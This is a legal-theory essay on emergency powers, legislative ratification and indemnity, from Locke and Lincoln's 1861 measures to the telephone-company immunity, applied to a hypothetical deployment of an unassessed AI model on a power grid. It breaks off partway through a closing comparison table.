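Gross leaves open the legal effect of a ratifying vote. A legislature may make the act lawful, as Congress did for several of Lincoln's measures of 1861, or only protect the official, as Congress did for Little. Voters can also ratify the act by re-electing the official, prosecutors can decline to charge, and juries can acquit. The legislature is therefore one of several groups that may judge the act, and its refusal to ratify doesn't guarantee a conviction.

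### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would make emergency powers lawful from the start but increasingly hard to keep. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators extended it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, and the one after that 70 percent. Every later extension would need 80 percent, so after six or seven months just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

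Ackerman expects a rule requiring a larger majority for later renewals of an emergency to influence the executive early. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use emergency powers moderately. The rule also helps cautious legislators, who can vote for the emergency while people are frightened and oppose it later without looking weak. South Africa's constitution already has such a rule, which Ackerman calls a breakthrough.

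Legislators also need information. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, and the governing majority would choose each committee's chair from three candidates nominated by the opposition. The executive would have to hand over all documents immediately, and the committees would decide what to publish. They would report to the legislature before each extension, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an opposition-led inquest would have a year to publish its findings.

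Here a legislative vote decides whether the powers continue. Officials who acted within their emergency powers in the first week need no forgiveness, even if the legislature votes against an extension.

Ackerman himself raises the objection that an elaborate emergency law may tempt officials to declare more emergencies. Requiring an 80 percent vote also lets a small party end a measure that is still needed, or trade its votes for something unrelated. He accepts some of this risk because he fears permanent emergencies more.

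His design suits mass detention, his main concern, because detention does more harm the longer it lasts and the state can end it by releasing people. But a dangerous AI model may do its worst damage in the first hour. A voting threshold that rises over six months can't limit that damage, although the documents and the inquest would still be useful.

### Posner and Vermeule against Dyzenhaus

Posner and Vermeule think that legislatures and courts should mostly defer to the executive during an emergency. In their view, a sensible government gives up some liberty for more security when a threat grows, and restores that liberty when the threat recedes. They think the executive should make this adjustment because it has better information than legislators or judges and can act faster and more secretly. Executives make mistakes, but Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to believe that legislators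 or judges would make fewer. Legislators and judges can panic too, and they have less time to learn the facts.

An executive who receives deference still faces limits. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does. Presidents need public trust and may accept outside scrutiny to win it. On this account, a legislature's later vote mainly signals political support or opposition. It may influence the executive a great deal, but legislators should be slow to replace the executive's judgment with their own.

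The argument for deferring to the executive is weaker for an AI deployment on the grid than for a military attack. The minister probably knows more than legislators about the attackers, which is a reason to defer on whether the danger was real. It is not a reason to defer on whether the model was safe, because the company knows more about the model than the minister does, and nobody has assessed how it behaves in a control room.

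The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues, against both Schmitt and the advocates of deference, that emergency action must remain under law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he describes two ways law can fail. In a legal black hole, officials face no legal control. In a grey hole, they face some formal control, such as a hearing or a review, but it is too weak to stop them from doing what they like. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. He also thinks Gross concedes too much to Schmitt by accepting that officials must sometimes act outside the law.

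He instead favours designing institutions that can review urgent or secret decisions properly. He discusses with approval Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears deportation cases that involve secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person facing deportation. A similar body for AI could keep security-cleared engineers on call to examine a model within hours.

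Dyzenhaus thinks the legislature does its main work before the emergency, when it creates such institutions. Afterwards it can still pass an indemnity act, which the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey saw as a way for Parliament to keep even unlawful emergency action under its control. But Dyzenhaus would not want the act to stop courts from asking whether officials had acted reasonably and in good faith. By his standard, a US agency's AI waiver comes close to a grey hole, because the agency's own chief AI officer grants it.

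Vermeule thinks this standard is unattainable. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), he argues that American administrative law has built-in black holes, where statutes exempt some military and emergency decisions from review, and grey holes, where review remains but judges who fear a disaster can apply flexible words such as "reasonable" very leniently. His argument seems right about judges who have only general words to apply, but it is less convincing about a specialist body with its own staff and access to secret evidence, since judges often defer because they lack both.

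### Seven verdicts on the grid minister

The table shows how each theory would apply if no exception in AI law covered the minister's use of the model on day 0.

| Theory | Was the act lawful? | Who judges it? | What does the vote on day 30 do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Against the statute, but rightful if it served the public good | The people, or a legislature that can meet freely and dismiss ministers | Nothing is required; it can punish abuse or limit future use |
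| Rossiter | Only if someone other than the minister had started lawful emergency powers | The body that controls those powers | Ends the powers, but doesn't cure a bad start |
| Schmitt | The sovereign's decision settles the question | Whoever can make the decision stick | Matters only if the legislature can enforce it |
| Gross | No | The public, directly or through the legislature | Makes the act lawful, forgives the minister or leaves the minister liable |
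| Ackerman | For one or two weeks, if a general emergency law covers it | The legislature, with opposition-led committees | Comes too late to keep the powers alive |
| Posner and Vermeule | Probably, because courts should read the minister's powers generously | Mainly the executive itself, then voters | Shows political support or opposition |
| Dyzenhaus | Only if the minister can show real legal authority | Courts and independent reviewers | Can indemnify, but should leave room for review |

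If the minister keeps quiet and a journalist reveals the deployment on day 10, Locke would still judge the act by whether it served the public, so his verdict stays the same. Gross's verdict changes because the minister has broken the condition on which the public might forgive the act. The minister has also broken Ackerman's emergency law, under which the committees should have received the documents on day 0. Posner and Vermeule might defend the silence if publicity would have helped the attackers, but that reason becomes weak after day 3.

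The theories also differ on what should happen if the minister leaves the model running after the attack ends, in case the attackers return. Rossiter would require the minister to switch it off, because he thought emergency powers should end with the crisis. Gross would want a separate justification for the extra weeks. Under Ackerman's rule, the powers would lapse by day 14 unless the legislature voted to extend them. Posner and Vermeule would largely let the executive decide whether the threat had passed.

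In variant B, the copied weights give the deployment a permanent effect, which violates one of Rossiter's conditions. Ackerman's rule can end the minister's powers but not the use of the copy. Gross's model is less affected, because it concerns what happens to the official. Locke would count the leaked copy against the minister, though he doesn't explain how to treat a harm nobody could have foreseen.

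Gross and Dyzenhaus give the legislature the most useful guidance for day 30. Gross explains why it should not treat a successful result as proof that the act was lawful, and Dyzenhaus explains why it should not forgive the minister without independently examining the evidence. Neither theory settles whether the minister should switch the model on at hour six. The law Ackerman proposes could at least specify which powers the minister had and when they would end, which is a strong reason to pass it before an attack.

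### A developer acting alone

These theories are all about public officials. Suppose instead that the minister is unreachable, and the company puts its model into the control rooms on its own initiative because it believes hospitals will soon lose power. None of the theories clearly permits the company to break the law.

Locke's prerogative belongs to whoever holds executive power, in trust for the people. He wrote that even a ruler who follows his own private will becomes "a single private person without power". He recognised that someone might break the law by an action that deserves "reward and pardon", but he left the decision to pardon to the ruler. The company therefore could not claim prerogative, though it could ask for a pardon.

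Rossiter and Ackerman give emergency powers to public authorities, so a company would need a statute or an official to bring it into their schemes. Dyzenhaus would ask for legal authority too. Posner and Vermeule's argument supports the company less than its speed and understanding of the model might suggest, because they also rely on elections and public opinion to restrain the executive. Voters can't remove the company's chief executive, and the company may profit from showing that its model can save a power grid.

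Gross's model is the easiest to adapt, because a company could break the law, disclose everything at once and accept the consequences. Yet Gross relies on the philosopher Michael Walzer's account of politicians who must sometimes do wrong to protect the public, and in Gross's summary, a moral person who isn't a political leader would refuse to act immorally. The penalties also differ. An official can lose office or face impeachment, while a large company might treat a fine as a business cost unless its managers were personally liable.

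A request from the minister would not solve the problem. Captain Little was a naval officer following the president's instructions, and the Supreme Court held that those instructions could not legalise what would otherwise have been "a plain trespass". The company's lawyers should not assume that a phone call from a minister will give it more protection.

The company might still have a defence under ordinary law. English and American courts sometimes excuse a private person who damages property to prevent a greater harm, such as the spread of a fire. A judge would examine whether the danger was imminent and whether the company had a reasonable alternative, such as a lawful tool or a public official it could have reached. The legislature could later pass an indemnity act for the company, but it would have no duty to do so.

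## Ratification: making an unauthorised act lawful afterwards

The legislature has to ratify the deployment in the grid example to make it lawful. Lawyers borrowed this idea from the law of agency, which deals with people who act on someone else's behalf. If an employee signs a warehouse lease without permission, the employer can reject the lease or adopt it. An employer who adopts it owes rent from the first day, as if the employee had had permission to sign.

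In *United States v. Heinszen* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to governments. An official who acts without authority is treated like the employee, and the legislature can adopt the official's act if it could have authorised that act beforehand. The adoption takes effect from the date of the original act, unless it would override rights that other people have acquired since then.

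### Lincoln acts without Congress

Fort Sumter fell to Confederate forces on April 13, 1861, while Congress was out of session. President Lincoln called up 75,000 militia and proclaimed a blockade of southern ports. He then called for volunteers to serve three years and ordered large additions to the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies.

On April 27 Lincoln also let the army's commander, Winfield Scott, suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, where necessary to keep the rail lines to Washington open. Soldiers could then arrest suspected insurgents without legal process and hold them indefinitely, as American Heritage's *Lincoln's Illegal Arrests* explains.

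Congress met on July 4, 82 days after the fall of Sumter. In his *July 4th Message to Congress* (1861), Lincoln defended the militia call and the first step towards a blockade as strictly legal. He was less sure about calling for volunteers and enlarging the army and navy. He had ordered these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress "would readily ratify them". He believed Congress could have authorised everything he had done, which is the test agency law sets for ratification. This came close to the open admission Gross asks of officials, though Lincoln never quite conceded that he had broken the law.

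On August 6, the U.S. Congress approved all of Lincoln's acts, proclamations and orders since March 4 "respecting the army and navy", along with those that called out or related to the militia or volunteers. The approval was in the third section of an act that also raised the pay of army privates to $13 a month. The section gave Lincoln's measures the same effect as if Congress had expressly authorised them beforehand.

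In May 1861 Lincoln promised recruits a $100 bounty on honourable discharge. According to the case summary on Justia, the Supreme Court later held that the clause in the August act validated this promise for a private who had enlisted on July 15, three weeks before Congress passed the act.

### What Congress left out

The act does not mention habeas corpus, and writers disagree about whether it covers the suspensions. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Habeas Corpus*, Congress ratified Lincoln's actions "in all respects". That phrase appears in the act, but it describes how fully Congress approved the listed measures and does not extend the list.

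A better argument for including the suspensions is that they were orders to the army. A note in the margin of the printed act also refers to Lincoln's proclamations 3 to 7. Proclamation 7 suspended habeas corpus in Key West and two other places in Florida, according to the *List of the Proclamations in This Volume*. But a marginal note guides readers and is not part of the law. Lincoln also made important suspensions through orders outside that numbered series. An order of July 2, printed in the war records collection *Prisoners of War*, let the army suspend habeas corpus between New York and Washington.

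Lincoln had separated the suspensions from the measures he wanted Congress to ratify. He argued that he had broken no law, because the Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion without naming who may order it, and he left any legislation to the "better judgment of Congress". Chief Justice Roger Taney had already rejected this view in *Ex parte Merryman*, and Lincoln had ignored the ruling, as *The Perils of Executive Power* recounts.

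After the war, the U.S. Congress passed another act that expressly approved "arrests and imprisonments" made under the president's authority, as well as military trials. Congress evidently knew how to approve detention expressly, which suggests that the 1861 act didn't cover it. This isn't proof, since legislators sometimes approve the same thing twice to be safe. Still, the narrower reading, that the 1861 act left detention out, seems more convincing because the act's list is specific and detention is a serious matter to approve by implication.

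Congress had the power to ratify the suspensions. Taney objected that the president had used a power belonging to Congress, so on his own view Congress could have authorised them. For almost two years, Congress neither clearly approved the arrests nor stopped them, and nobody was released as a result of its silence. It settled the question for the future only in the Habeas Corpus Act, which became law on March 3, 1863 and also gave officers some protection from lawsuits, according to Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*.

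### The Prize Cases

The blockade reached the Supreme Court because the navy had captured merchant ships before Congress acted. One was the *Amy Warwick*, which belonged to owners in Richmond, Virginia, and was carrying 5,100 bags of coffee from Rio de Janeiro. Its captain didn't know there was a war. The others included a British ship carrying tobacco and a Mexican schooner carrying flour. The owners argued that the captures were unlawful and asked for their property back.

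The owners of ships and cargo seized under Lincoln's blockade lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Prize Cases* (1863). Justice Robert Grier reasoned mainly that a civil war existed in fact, so the president could blockade enemy ports without waiting for Congress. He added that if Lincoln had needed approval, the act of August 1861 had "operated to perfectly cure the defect". He said this "without admitting that such an act was necessary", so the case is weaker authority on ratification than it first appears. When he quoted the act, he replaced the words that limited it to military measures with "&c.", which made it look broader than it was.

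Justice Samuel Nelson, writing for the four dissenters, thought that no later vote could validate the captures made before Congress recognised the war on July 13, 1861. If the captures needed ratification, the owners had been trading lawfully when the navy took their ships. Confiscating the ships under a later act would punish the owners for conduct that was legal at the time. Grier accepted that this objection might carry some weight in a criminal trial, but not in a court that applied the international law of war.

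Nelson's objection would matter in the grid case if an engineer had refused to follow the model's instructions on day 0. Congress could make the minister's order valid from that day, but the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the government could not then prosecute the engineer for disobeying an order that had no legal force at the time.

### Conditions and limits

The dispute in *Heinszen* arose from import duties that the president imposed in the Philippines after the United States occupied them in 1898. He could do this during the war with Spain, but once the peace treaty took effect he needed authority from Congress, which he did not have. Importers sued for refunds, arguing that Congress could not ratify the duties because it could not have delegated its tariff power to the president. The Supreme Court accepted that the power to ratify depended on the power to delegate,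 but held that Congress could delegate its tariff power in the Philippines.

A legislature can't ratify a breach of rules that it had no power to waive. For example, a US state legislature can't excuse a breach of federal law. The parliament of an EU country couldn't ratify the use of a grid model that the EU's AI Act prohibited, although it could approve a breach of a purely national rule.

The agent must also have acted for the principal. In *Heinszen*, officials had collected the duties in the name of the United States. A company that acts at a minister's request may come close to meeting this requirement, but one that acts alone is acting for itself. The best precedent for a company that acted alone is a remark by Justice Joseph Story, which Grier quoted, that a government might ratify a private person's unauthorised capture of enemy property. The company would have to show that it, too,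 had acted for the country and not just for its own business.

Ratification also needs clear words. In 1902 Congress approved some of the president's measures in the Philippines, but the Supreme Court found the language too ambiguous to cover the disputed duties. According to the summary of the Court's May 1906 ruling, a ratifying act "will not be extended to cover what was not" intended. A month later, Congress passed an act that expressly legalised and ratified the duties and their collection. In *Heinszen* the Court gave effect to that act even though the importer had sued before Congress passed it. On this reasoning, a lawsuit against the grid minister on day 12 would not prevent ratification on day 30.

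The importers also claimed that ratification took their property without due process or compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that their right to a refund had always been subject to Congress's right to ratify. Two justices dissented. The majority's answer gives a legislature considerable power over people's money, and the Court later qualified it in *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937).

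In that case, President Roosevelt had abolished the federal Shipping Board by executive order and moved its powers to the secretary of commerce, who then cancelled some shipping companies' rates. The companies challenged the transfer. The Court held that Congress had since approved the secretary's use of these powers, but it distinguished between repairing an administrative mistake "without injustice" and inventing liabilities for past conduct. The companies had already had a hearing and access to a court, so the retroactive approval did not deprive them of anything substantial.

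During the Second World War, the U.S. government held Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen, in a relocation centre for people of Japanese ancestry, although it conceded that she was loyal. The Supreme Court ordered her unconditional release in *Ex parte Endo* (1944). It read the wartime measures narrowly because they affected constitutional liberties, and found that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the detention of citizens whose loyalty was not in doubt. The majority did not decide whether Congress could have authorised it.

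Justice Owen Roberts did decide that question. He thought Congress had ratified the detention, but voted to free Endo because holding her violated due process. That result follows from the agency rule, because a legislature can't authorise a violation of the constitution in advance and so can't ratify one afterwards.

It is less certain that ratification requires knowledge of what is being ratified. An employer who adopts a lease without knowing its main terms can usually back out later. In *Heinszen*, though, the Court did not examine what members of Congress knew, because the 1906 act was explicit. Courts probably wouldn't strike down a ratifying act on the ground that a minister had misled the legislators who passed it. Knowledge matters much more when the government asks judges to infer approval from Congress's conduct, without an express ratification.

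### Funding and silence

In *Endo* the government pointed to the money Congress had voted for the War Relocation Authority, which ran the centres. Official reports and committee hearings had described the rules under which people could leave. The Court accepted that Congress can ratify by funding a programme, but said the spending act must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had voted a lump sum for the whole programme, so it might have wanted to feed and house the detainees without approving every reason for holding them.

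The government had won a similar argument three years earlier, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941). The secretary of the interior was charging Nevada ranchers for temporary grazing licences, at five cents a month for each head of cattle and one cent for each sheep. The ranchers objected that Congress had authorised only longer permits with individually adjusted fees. The Court held that Congress had ratified the secretary's actions, because it knew about the temporary licences from annual reports, hearings and floor speeches, and from 1936 to 1940 it repeatedly voted to spend a quarter of the proceeds on improving the land.

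Roberts wrote the opinion in *Brooks*, and in *Endo* he complained that the majority was newly requiring a spending act to single out the disputed part of a programme. He had a point, because Congress had been well informed both times, but there are good reasons to treat the cases differently. In *Brooks*, Congress was spending the grazing fees themselves, so it could hardly have objected to their collection. Endo had also lost years of freedom, a much greater harm than the few cents per animal the ranchers stood to lose.

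The stricter rule is better for emergency AI. Legislators often have to pass a budget to keep the government running, so a vote for a large cybersecurity fund is weak evidence of what they think of one model. If the fund paid for the grid deployment without naming it, judges who followed *Endo* should find no ratification. They might find it if legislators had read a report on the skipped assessment and then voted money specifically to run that model in the control rooms.

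Approval is harder to infer from silence, because a legislature that does nothing may be divided, busy or unaware. In *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether President Taft could withdraw oil lands that Congress had opened to private buyers. It ruled for the government based on long-continued practice and left open whether he would have had the power without that practice. According to Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson later described a "zone of twilight" in which Congress has neither granted nor denied a power and the president's authority is uncertain.

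The first emergency AI deployment would have no long practice to support it. But if a legislature let ten of them pass without objecting, the government's lawyers could start to argue that the legislature had accepted them. A legislature that doesn't want this result should object on the record, even if it has no time to pass a law.

Courts still use the older cases. In *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024), a dispute about Chinese surveillance equipment, the federal appeals court in Washington relied on the ratification rule. Go Syfert lists the case on its page for *United States v. Heinszen & Co*. In *Florida v. Becerra* (2021), which concerned pandemic rules for cruise ships, a judge cited *Swayne & Hoyt* for Congress's power to validate unauthorised official acts and *Heinszen* for the requirement that Congress do so clearly. The judge found no express ratification.

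### Is a later vote as democratic as an earlier one?

If ratification has the same legal effect as prior approval, it is tempting to think that it has the same democratic legitimacy. The argument needs four premises:

1. The same representatives vote under the same procedure.
2. They decide the same question.
3. They are as free to say no.
4. They know at least as much as they would have known before.

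The first premise is often close to true when the vote follows within weeks, but it becomes doubtful after a long delay. In the Indian rent case, the provincial legislature passed its ratifying act about seven years after the orders.

The second premise is false in most emergencies. Before the grid deployment, legislators would have been deciding whether to risk putting an unassessed model in the control rooms. On day 30 they have to decide what should happen to contracts, orders and lawsuits now that somebody has taken that risk. A legislator who would have opposed the deployment could reasonably vote to ratify it.

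This is the problem of the accomplished fact, and it also weakens the third premise. Suppose legislators would have expected $3 billion of benefit and $5 billion of harm from the model, and would have refused permission. By day 30, any benefit or harm the model caused during the attack has already happened. If refusing to ratify the act would void contracts and start lawsuits costing $1 billion, while ratifying it would only weaken deterrence by an amount that is hard to estimate, legislators may approve an act they would have forbidden. A minister who foresees this has less reason to ask permission first.

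The events of 1861 are weaker evidence for this problem than they seem, because most of the members who remained in Congress supported the war and might well have approved the troops beforehand. Refusal would still have thrown doubt on the legal position of new regiments in the middle of a war, and members who voted against the act would also have been voting against a pay rise for soldiers. The Philippine duties are a better example. Congress explicitly ratified them only after the government had lost in court, when officials had already spent the money on running the islands. Refusal would have left the Treasury owing refunds.

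Legislators can reduce the pressure by splitting the vote. For example, they could validate the contracts of suppliers who acted in good faith and refuse to approve the minister's decision. In 1861 Congress approved the troops but did not clearly approve the detentions, which shows that it had some freedom to choose. That freedom is of limited use if the executive continues with the part Congress did not approve.

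The fourth premise has some merit, because legislators who vote later can see how the measure turned out. But much of their information comes from the people whose conduct they are judging. Lincoln promised Congress reports with the details "deemed necessary and convenient", and his departments offered to add anything the reports left out. When the House asked for the attorney general's opinion on habeas corpus, he sent it the next day, "by permission of the President".

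The executive may also influence when the legislature votes. Nelson thought Congress could have assembled within thirty days in 1861, while Lincoln replied to his critics that the rebellion might have prevented Congress from meeting at all. In the grid case, the minister and the company hold most of the technical records and choose when to disclose the deployment.

A later vote can therefore make an act fully valid in law while being weaker evidence that representatives would have consented beforehand. Such a vote comes closest to prior consent when legislators vote soon after the act, have independent access to the facts, and can refuse without punishing people who did nothing wrong.

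### A ratifying act for the grid

There seems to be no public example, as of October 2026, of a legislature ratifying an emergency AI deployment. One might be hard to notice, since a legislature can put a ratifying clause in an act on another subject, as Congress did in 1861. That clause is still a useful model, because it names a class of measures, a starting date and the legal effect. An act for the grid should be narrower and would have to do the following:

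1. **Identify the deployment.** Name the model and its version, the control rooms, the minister's instruction and the period from hour six on day 0 to the end of the attack on day 3.
2. **Name the breach.** State which assessment the minister and the company skipped, and list the facts they have disclosed about the model and the attack.
3. **Validate the act.** Provide that the deployment has the same legal effect as if the legislature had authorised it before hour six.
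4. **List the consequences.** Cover the supply contract, the payments, the minister's orders to utilities and the work of staff who followed those orders.
5. **Protect other people's rights.** Preserve claims for injury and damage, or provide compensation, and create no retroactive offences.
6. **Limit the approval.** Exclude other models, future emergencies and any use after day 3, which would need a separate vote.
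7. **Deal with concealment.** Withdraw the benefit of the act from the minister or the company if either hid an important fact, while leaving utilities and their staff protected.

The last clause partly solves the problem of knowledge, since a court could enforce it without determining what each legislator believed. It also gives the company a reason to hand over unfavourable test results before the vote.

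The act would change who owes money and whose orders were valid, but not what happened in the control rooms. If the model opened a circuit breaker on day 0 and a hospital lost power, the legislature could declare the instruction lawful, but the patients would still have been without electricity. In variant B, the people who copied the weights would still have them. By contrast, ratification in the earlier cases covered losses that the law could also have made good. In *Heinszen* the government could have repaid the duties, and in *The Prize Cases* it could have returned the ships or paid for them.

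## Indemnity: protecting those who broke the law in an emergency

A legislature that refuses to ratify the grid deployment may still not want the minister, the company's engineers or the control-room staff taken to court. It can pass an indemnity act, which leaves the deployment unlawful but protects some or all of them from the consequences. Anyone the model injured could then lose the right to sue.

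### What indemnity covers

In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, Dicey used the term "act of indemnity" more broadly, to include ratification. He called such acts "the legalisation of illegality".

Lawful conduct needs no indemnity, however harsh it is. Dicey's example of someone who needs it is a magistrate who fears an invasion and locks up suspects without legal authority. The magistrate may be doing a moral duty and a great service to the country, but the prisoners can still sue. A cautious magistrate who arrests nobody may annoy patriots but can't end up in court. The grid minister faces the same choice, because leaving the unassessed model off is legally safe even if hospitals lose power. If legislatures never granted indemnity, officials would have a strong reason to do nothing, which is the best argument for indemnity.

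The jurist Frederick Pollock thought that necessity could make some of these emergency actions lawful, and that indemnity acts mainly settled doubts and compensated innocent people. Dicey replied that Parliament had repeatedly passed indemnity acts for people who had plainly broken the law. The history supports Dicey, but Pollock was right that an indemnity act can also provide compensation for the people who were harmed.

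A pardon normally comes from the executive and removes criminal punishment but not a victim's claim for damages. A legislature can remove both by granting indemnity. According to LankaLaw's *Abeyesekere v. Jayatileke* (2024), the report of a case from colonial Ceylon, the supreme legislative authority "can interfere with any right of action".

A company buys insurance before anything goes wrong. If something does, the company is still liable, but the insurer pays. Immunity granted in advance prevents the company from becoming liable for the conduct covered, so nobody has to decide later whether to forgive that conduct.

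### Paying the claim or blocking it

A legislature can protect an official by paying the damages or by stopping the lawsuit. Congress paid the damages for Captain George Little, who had seized the Danish ship *Flying Fish* on President Adams's order. The trial judge had ordered the ship returned but refused damages, because Little had good reason to suspect that it was American.

In *Little v. Bareme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to excuse an officer who followed orders, which would have left the owner to seek payment from the US government through negotiation. Marshall's colleagues changed his mind. Because the Supreme Court held Little liable, the owner got an enforceable claim against a named person, and the public eventually bore the cost of the president's mistaken order. But Little waited almost three years to learn whether Congress would repay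 him.

British officials faced less uncertainty. When naval officers negligently caused collisions, the Admiralty almost always paid the damages, according to Dicey.

In the Habeas Corpus Act of 1863, Congress made an order from President Lincoln, or under his authority, a defence to lawsuits and prosecutions over arrests, searches and seizures during the rebellion. Defendants could move their cases from state to federal courts, and victims had only two years to sue.

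Lambdin Milligan's case shows how much a time limit can reduce damages. Milligan was an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War. A military commission sentenced him to death in 1864, and the Supreme Court held in 1866 that the commission had no power to try him. He then sued the general responsible and several others. A jury found in his favour in 1871, but the two-year limit excluded most of his imprisonment, and he received five dollars.

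### Governor Eyre and Alexander Phillips

In October 1865 rebels in Jamaica burned the courthouse at Morant Bay, and 18 people died. Governor Edward John Eyre proclaimed martial law in the surrounding county but not in Kingston, the main town. The forces that suppressed the revolt killed 439 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 houses, according to Peter Handford's *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws* (2008). Eyre had George William Gordon, a political opponent, arrested in Kingston and taken into the martial-law area, where a court martial sentenced him to hang.

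A week after Gordon's arrest, the authorities took Alexander Phillips to Morant Bay on the same warship. Phillips later claimed that they had arrested him at his house, handcuffed him, and had him beaten and flogged. They released him without a trial.

Jamaica's legislature took up an indemnity bill on November 7, and Eyre himself signed it on November 10. It covered everything done in good faith to suppress the revolt under martial law. The Court of Queen's Bench's judgment in *Philips v Eyre* sets out its terms, which blocked "all personal actions, suits, indictments, prosecutions". A royal commission arrived from Britain ten weeks later and concluded that Eyre had ended the revolt quickly but the punishments had been excessive. The legislature had therefore forgiven the acts before anyone had investigated them. It also represented very few of the victims. In 1863 only 1,799 white men could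 vote, in a population of about 450,000.

John Stuart Mill and other prominent critics tried to have Eyre and two officers prosecuted in England, but local magistrates and two grand juries refused to let the cases proceed. Phillips then sued Eyre for assault and false imprisonment. Sympathisers paid Phillips's expenses, and he turned down money to drop the case.

He raised three main objections to the indemnity act, and Justice Willes rejected all of them in 1870:

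- **Eyre had approved his own protection.** Willes answered that the rule against bias applies to judges, not to lawmakers.
- **A retrospective law was contrary to natural justice.** Willes applied the usual rule on ratification. He added that such laws often do good, and gave the example of a statute that validated marriages by Presbyterian ministers in Ireland.
- **A colonial law could not block a lawsuit in England.** Willes held that an English court could award damages only if the act was unjustifiable where it happened. The indemnity act had justified it in Jamaica.

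The comparison with marriages is weak. Validating a marriage gives a couple what they wanted, whereas the Jamaican act took away Phillips's claim and gave him nothing in return. Eyre lost his post, but the British government later paid his legal costs and granted him a pension.

The act also kept evidence out of court. Tom Frost's *Phillips v Eyre* quotes an 1867 letter in which John Peter Grant, a later governor, wrote that "very few will ever hear of the tenth part" of what had happened.

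### Narrow acts and compensation

Lawmakers can write a narrower indemnity act. An 1801 British statute protected officials who, since 1793, had arrested or detained people suspected of treason. Dicey thought an official could still have been punished for "reckless cruelty to a political prisoner." But a later act can widen the protection. After the Irish rebellion of 1798, the first indemnity act failed to protect Thomas Judkin Fitzgerald, a sheriff notorious for flogging suspects, so the Irish Parliament passed another that apparently did.

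Courts usually won't add limits that the legislature left out. In 1907 the Privy Council, the highest court for British colonies, refused to consider the "policy or expediency or wisdom" of an indemnity act from Natal in southern Africa, as *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 1)* recounts.

Britain's Indemnity Act of 1920 blocked most lawsuits over acts that officials had done in good faith during the First World War, but let people seek compensation from a special tribunal for direct losses to their property or business. Wrongful detention did not count as such a loss. Parliament dealt with that kind of harm in 1923, when it indemnified the home secretary for unlawfully deporting about a hundred people to Ireland for internment and set up a tribunal to compensate them.

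### The telephone companies

The closest precedent for an AI developer is a law that protected American telephone companies. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required, and telephone companies helped. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The next month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described equipment that sent copies of internet traffic to a secret room in San Francisco.

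About forty lawsuits followed. Federal law set minimum damages for each victim, so a company with millions of customers could owe an enormous sum. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case against AT&T. He thought no reasonable company could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had responded to a president's request in a crisis and had relied on assurances that it was lawful. The companies also couldn't defend themselves properly, because the government insisted on keeping the evidence secret. If the lawsuits ruined them, other companies might refuse to help in the next emergency.

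Opponents replied that the law already protected a company that had a proper written certification from the attorney general, and that large telephone companies have lawyers who know this. The lawsuits were also one of the few ways to find out what the NSA had done. One company, Qwest, had reportedly turned the agency down because of legal doubts, and immunity would make its caution look foolish.

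The House passed a bill without retroactive immunity in March 2008, but Congress agreed on a compromise that became law on July 10. The protection worked in stages:

1. The attorney general certified to the court that a company met one of several conditions. The most important condition concerned help between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, for a programme that the president had authorised to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. The company must have received a written request stating that the programme was authorised and lawful.
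2. A company that had not helped at all also qualified, so a dismissal did not reveal who had taken part.
3. The judge checked whether substantial evidence supported the certification, and could do so in secret.
4. If it did, the judge had to dismiss the lawsuit.

Judge Walker dismissed the cases in 2009 without having to decide whether the surveillance was legal or whether the company had reasonably believed it was. An appeals court upheld the main part of the law in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012.

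The law left customers free to sue the government, but the main attempts failed because of secrecy and the government's own immunity. Congress also ordered inspectors general to review the programme. Their unclassified report, published in 2009, gave the public some information about the surveillance, but the customers received no money from the companies.

The compromise was generous because it protected careless companies as fully as careful ones. A company that had agreed to the request without reading it got the same protection as one that had questioned it for weeks before agreeing.

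### Immunity before the emergency

In 2005 Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which covers vaccines and other medical products. When the health secretary declares an emergency, or a credible risk of one, those who make, distribute or administer the covered products become immune from most lawsuits. Victims can still sue over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, but they must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court in Washington.

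Other people with serious injuries can apply to a fund that covers medical costs, some lost income and death benefits. They normally have one year from receiving the product to apply, and no court can review the fund's decision. By 2025 people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products, and the fund had paid fewer than 100. Some of the rejected claims were probably weak or late, but a compensation fund can exist in law and still pay very few people.

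Immunity granted in advance lets a company act quickly because its lawyers can read the terms beforehand. But the company also has less reason to be careful, and the legislature gives up much of its power to distinguish good decisions from bad ones later. The PREP Act partly makes up for this by requiring covered products to have some form of regulatory approval or authorisation, which an unassessed grid model would not have.

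| Measure | Who was protected | Who paid | What victims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Little, 1807 | A naval officer | Congress repaid him | Time; the shipowner kept the claim |
| Habeas Corpus Act, 1863 | Officers acting under presidential orders | Victims bore most blocked losses | The claim, or most of its value |
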